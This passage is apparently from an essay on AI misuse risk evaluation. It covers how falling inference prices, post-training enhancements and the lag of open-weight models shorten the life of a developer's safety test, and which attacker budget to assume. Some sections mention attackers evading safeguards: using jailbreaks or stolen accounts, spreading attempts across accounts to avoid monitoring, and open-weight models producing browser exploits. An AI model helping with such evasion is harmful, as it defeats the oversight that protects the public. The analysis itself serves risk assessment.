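Tenfold is a round number, and measured rates vary widely around it. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. It fell 13-fold a year on average. The decline was fastest just after a model first reached the score, at 75-fold a year, and slowed to 4.7-fold a year after two years. This may be because companies charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. Capability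 thresholds usually concern new abilities, so the faster early rate may be more relevant.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that prices fell somewhat more slowly, by five- to tenfold a year, between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the price of tokens by the number each model used, because a reasoning model can be cheaper per token and still cost more per answer. Epoch AI had earlier estimated, from token prices alone, that prices fell between 9- and 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues also found that prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores on a science benchmark and 1.7-fold for the lowest.

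*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) gives the slowest estimate of the decline. Its price index, which adjusts for the quality of the models on sale, roughly halved each year. But the cost of a completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models increased the number of tokens used per task faster than token prices fell.

These estimates differ partly because Zhu's index covers a market of 3,208 models, many of which no careful buyer would choose for a given task, whereas Roodman and Bye looked for the cheapest model that was good enough. An attacker who compares models before choosing one is closer to Roodman and Bye's case. But benchmark questions are shorter and easier to check than most attacks, and Roodman and Bye warn against treating their numbers as exact.

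The limited evidence from cybersecurity also suggests that costs fall quickly. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released four months later. Those tasks were easy for both models, so the comparison doesn't show how quickly the hardest attacks get cheaper.

### How long a verdict lasts

The table applies these rates to the $1 million attack, assuming its whole cost is computing. The first row assumes the early decline slows evenly over two years.

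| Rate of decline | Cost after one year | Cost after two years | Time until it costs $10,000 | How long a tenfold margin lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75-fold a year at first, slowing to 4.7-fold (Roodman and Bye) | $27,000 | $2,900 | 16 months | 7 months |
| 13-fold a year (Roodman and Bye, average) | $77,000 | $5,900 | 22 months | 11 months |
| 5-fold a year (Gundlach and colleagues, lower estimate) | $200,000 | $40,000 | 34 months | 17 months |
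| 2.1-fold a year (Zhu) | $480,000 | $230,000 | 76 months | 38 months |

The last column can be used to convert a safety buffer between money and time. Suppose a developer expects attackers to have $10,000, tests with $100,000 and finds no danger. Its tenfold budget margin lasts 7 to 38 months, depending on the rate. A developer that wants its finding to hold for six months has to test with 1.4 to 7.3 times the attacker's budget.

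A verdict also goes out of date sooner if the result was close to the threshold. In the water treatment example, the $100,000 attacker would cross the threshold with 117 attempts instead of 100, which requires prices to fall by about 15%. That takes three weeks if prices fall 13-fold a year, and only eleven weeks even at Zhu's slower rate. The $1,000 attacker needs 106 attempts instead of one, which takes 22 months at the faster rate and more than six years at the slower. Testing every six months would therefore be too infrequent for the $100,000 attacker and more frequent than price alone requires for the $1,000 attacker.

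Most of the decline comes from new models. When Zhu followed the same models over time, their prices fell by only about 10% a year. A developer's own model may therefore be hardly cheaper to misuse than when it was tested, while attackers have moved to a newer model that does the same thing for a fraction of the price. An expiry date on the old test helps with this only if the developer also considers what other companies have released.

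Falling costs affect rich attackers too. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of falling training costs. Each year, more people can afford a given capability, while those who spend the most can reach capabilities that nobody had before. For misuse, this means the danger from a group with $10 million depends on today's best models, while the danger from an amateur depends more on what the best models could do a year or two ago. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the leading models rose 3- to 18-fold a year, so an attacker with a fixed budget can afford less use of the newest models each year.

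### What attackers can add after training

An attacker can also make an existing model more capable. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed methods such as giving a model a web browser, letting copies of it divide up a task, or generating many answers and choosing the best. To compare these methods, they estimated how much extra computing power in training would have produced the same improvement.

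Most of the methods improved a model as much as increasing its training compute more than fivefold, and some as much as increasing it more than twentyfold. Any further training they required typically cost less than 1% of the original training run, and sometimes less than 0.01%. For GPT-4, which cost roughly $50 million in computing power to train, 1% is $500,000 and 0.01% is $5,000. A group with $100,000 could therefore have afforded some of these improvements to a model it could not have afforded to train.

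These estimates are old and were rough even in 2023. Davidson and colleagues took the results from other papers, which may have featured the benchmarks where each method worked best. A twentyfold gain in arithmetic from access to a calculator, for instance, does not help with chemistry. Davidson and colleagues also expected diminishing returns from combining methods.

More recent findings support the general point but suggest that the gain depends on the method. By 2026, better models and agent software could solve the hacking challenges that most of RAND's novices had failed to solve, but OpenAI's retraining of gpt-oss in 2025 hadn't raised it to o3's level.

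Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* gives one reason why extra training may be a poor use of an attacker's money. He estimates from OpenAI's published results that reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) needs 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from using 100 times more compute for inference. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) questions how much can be concluded from so little data, and argues that the cost of reaching any given capability falls quickly anyway.

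If Ord is roughly right, a small group should usually buy longer runs instead of training the model. But it has to pay for a longer run each time it attacks. A hundredfold increase turns a $10 run into a $1,000 run, which is affordable for one valuable target but not for 10,000 small ones. Training makes more sense for a group that plans to attack many targets, or that can publish the improved model for others to use.

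Davidson and colleagues concluded that developers should treat test results as a lower bound on what a model can do and add a buffer. One way to add a buffer is to set a low bar for passing. Anthropic's 2023 policy, for example, counted a task as passed if the model succeeded just 10% of the time. Davidson and colleagues also noted that a developer may need less of a buffer if it monitors how people use its model and can block a dangerous improvement, which it can't do once the weights are public.

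### The lag of open-weight models

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, Epoch AI, October 2026) estimates how long closed models stay ahead in cybersecurity. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 on the paper's index, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, caution that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

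Estimates of the general lag are shorter. For January to May, Edwards and Emberson (2026) estimated an average lag of four months in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*. In December, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind closed models. The gap was 64 days when the model came out a month earlier, and it grows each day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Raschka compared only publicly available models, so the lag behind the best unreleased models is probably longer.

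The lag is roughly how long a developer's refusals, account bans and vetting keep a new ability from people who can't get around them. If prices drop 13-fold a year, then over six and a half months the price of a given ability also falls to about a quarter of what it was. An attack that costs $1 million with a closed model might then cost $250,000 with an open one, and the attacker would no longer need a jailbreak or a stolen account. The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

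Serious attacks can now fit within an amateur's budget. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) used GLM-5.3 to produce working attacks on the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each, starting from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users.

Uren (2026) concludes in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that there is little point in arguing over access to one powerful closed model. This is true of abilities that open models already have, where restrictions burden honest users but stop few attackers. The argument is less convincing for newer abilities. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weight model for hacking at its release, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. AISI sees the lag between open and closed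 models as time for defenders to prepare. Six months is long enough to use a closed model to find and fix many flaws, but replacing the controllers in thousands of water plants would take far longer.

### The worst plausible attacker or a realistic one

Some of this evidence favours testing against the worst plausible attacker, meaning the most capable group that might want to use the model. Tests give only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve with the model, prices fall, techniques spread, and a single success may be enough to cause a disaster. A developer that plans for the strongest attacker is also less exposed to mistakes about which attackers exist.

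The main problem with assuming a richer attacker is that almost any model looks dangerous with enough money behind it. If the model in the water treatment example succeeded once in a million attempts instead of once in a thousand, an attacker with $1 billion would still have a 63% chance of success. Developers can't use a threshold that nearly every model crosses to decide which models need protection. Supporters of the worst-case approach can reply that such an attacker hardly needs the model, so the uplift requirement already excludes this case. That reply holds only if developers measure the attacker's abilities without the model as carefully as they measure the model, and they have little data on what a state could do by itself.

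A realistic assumption keeps restrictions in proportion to the threat from the people likely to misuse the model, and lets defenders keep useful tools. Outsiders can also compare the assumption with reports of real attacks. But those reports seldom show how much the attackers spent, and developers have a commercial reason to guess low. Developers can best address these problems by publishing the assumed budget and revising it as evidence comes in. This would expose a low guess to criticism but wouldn't correct it before the model's release.

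Whether the developer can undo a mistake is a better guide to which attacker to assume than a general preference for caution. The developer of a hosted model can watch for misuse and tighten safeguards within days, so it may be enough to assume a realistic attacker, plus a margin to cover the time until the next test. A group with $10 million would have to buy its 10,000 attempts from the provider, which has a fair chance of noticing unless the group spreads them over many accounts. If the weights are published or stolen, anyone with a copy can run those attempts in private for years. In these cases it makes more sense to assume the richest attacker who would gain from the model, and to allow for several years of falling prices.

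The exception is an attack that could cause a catastrophe before the developer reacts. Monitoring can't undo the harm from a self-spreading attack that takes a few hours, so the developer would need to assume a richer attacker even for a hosted model.

### Costs that AI does not lower

The falling prices apply only to the part of an attack that a model can do. Suppose the $1 million attack needs $800,000 of computing and $200,000 of equipment and people. If the price of computing falls 13-fold a year, then after two years the computing costs less than $5,000, but the attack still costs about $205,000. A lone professional with $10,000 can't afford it however cheap AI becomes. A developer that applied the falling price to the whole attack would greatly overstate the number of people who could carry it out.

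This matters most in biology, which depends on materials and laboratory work. A more accurate model might lead to fewer failed experiments and so reduce the material needed, but the attacker would still have to buy the rest.

A secret is harder to keep when more people know it. If each member of a group has a 5% chance of giving it away, a group of ten keeps its secret about 60% of the time. If a model replaces seven of them, the remaining three keep it about 86% of the time, even though none of them has become more discreet. AI can therefore make secrecy easier, at least for attacks that a few people can carry out. Buying materials or hiding a laboratory carries its own risk of discovery, which a smaller team may not reduce.

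Cheap AI doesn't give anyone a reason to poison a water supply, so it adds attackers only where a lack of money or skill was all that held people back. That is probably true of many potential fraudsters and far fewer potential mass murderers. The result in the example therefore depends more on the assumed 10,000 amateurs than on any other invented number. If only ten of them would try, the model would add about 0.01 expected successes instead of ten.

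A group also has to recruit people, pay them and keep them working together after failures. AI agents can do much of the planning and paperwork, but they can't make accomplices trust each other.
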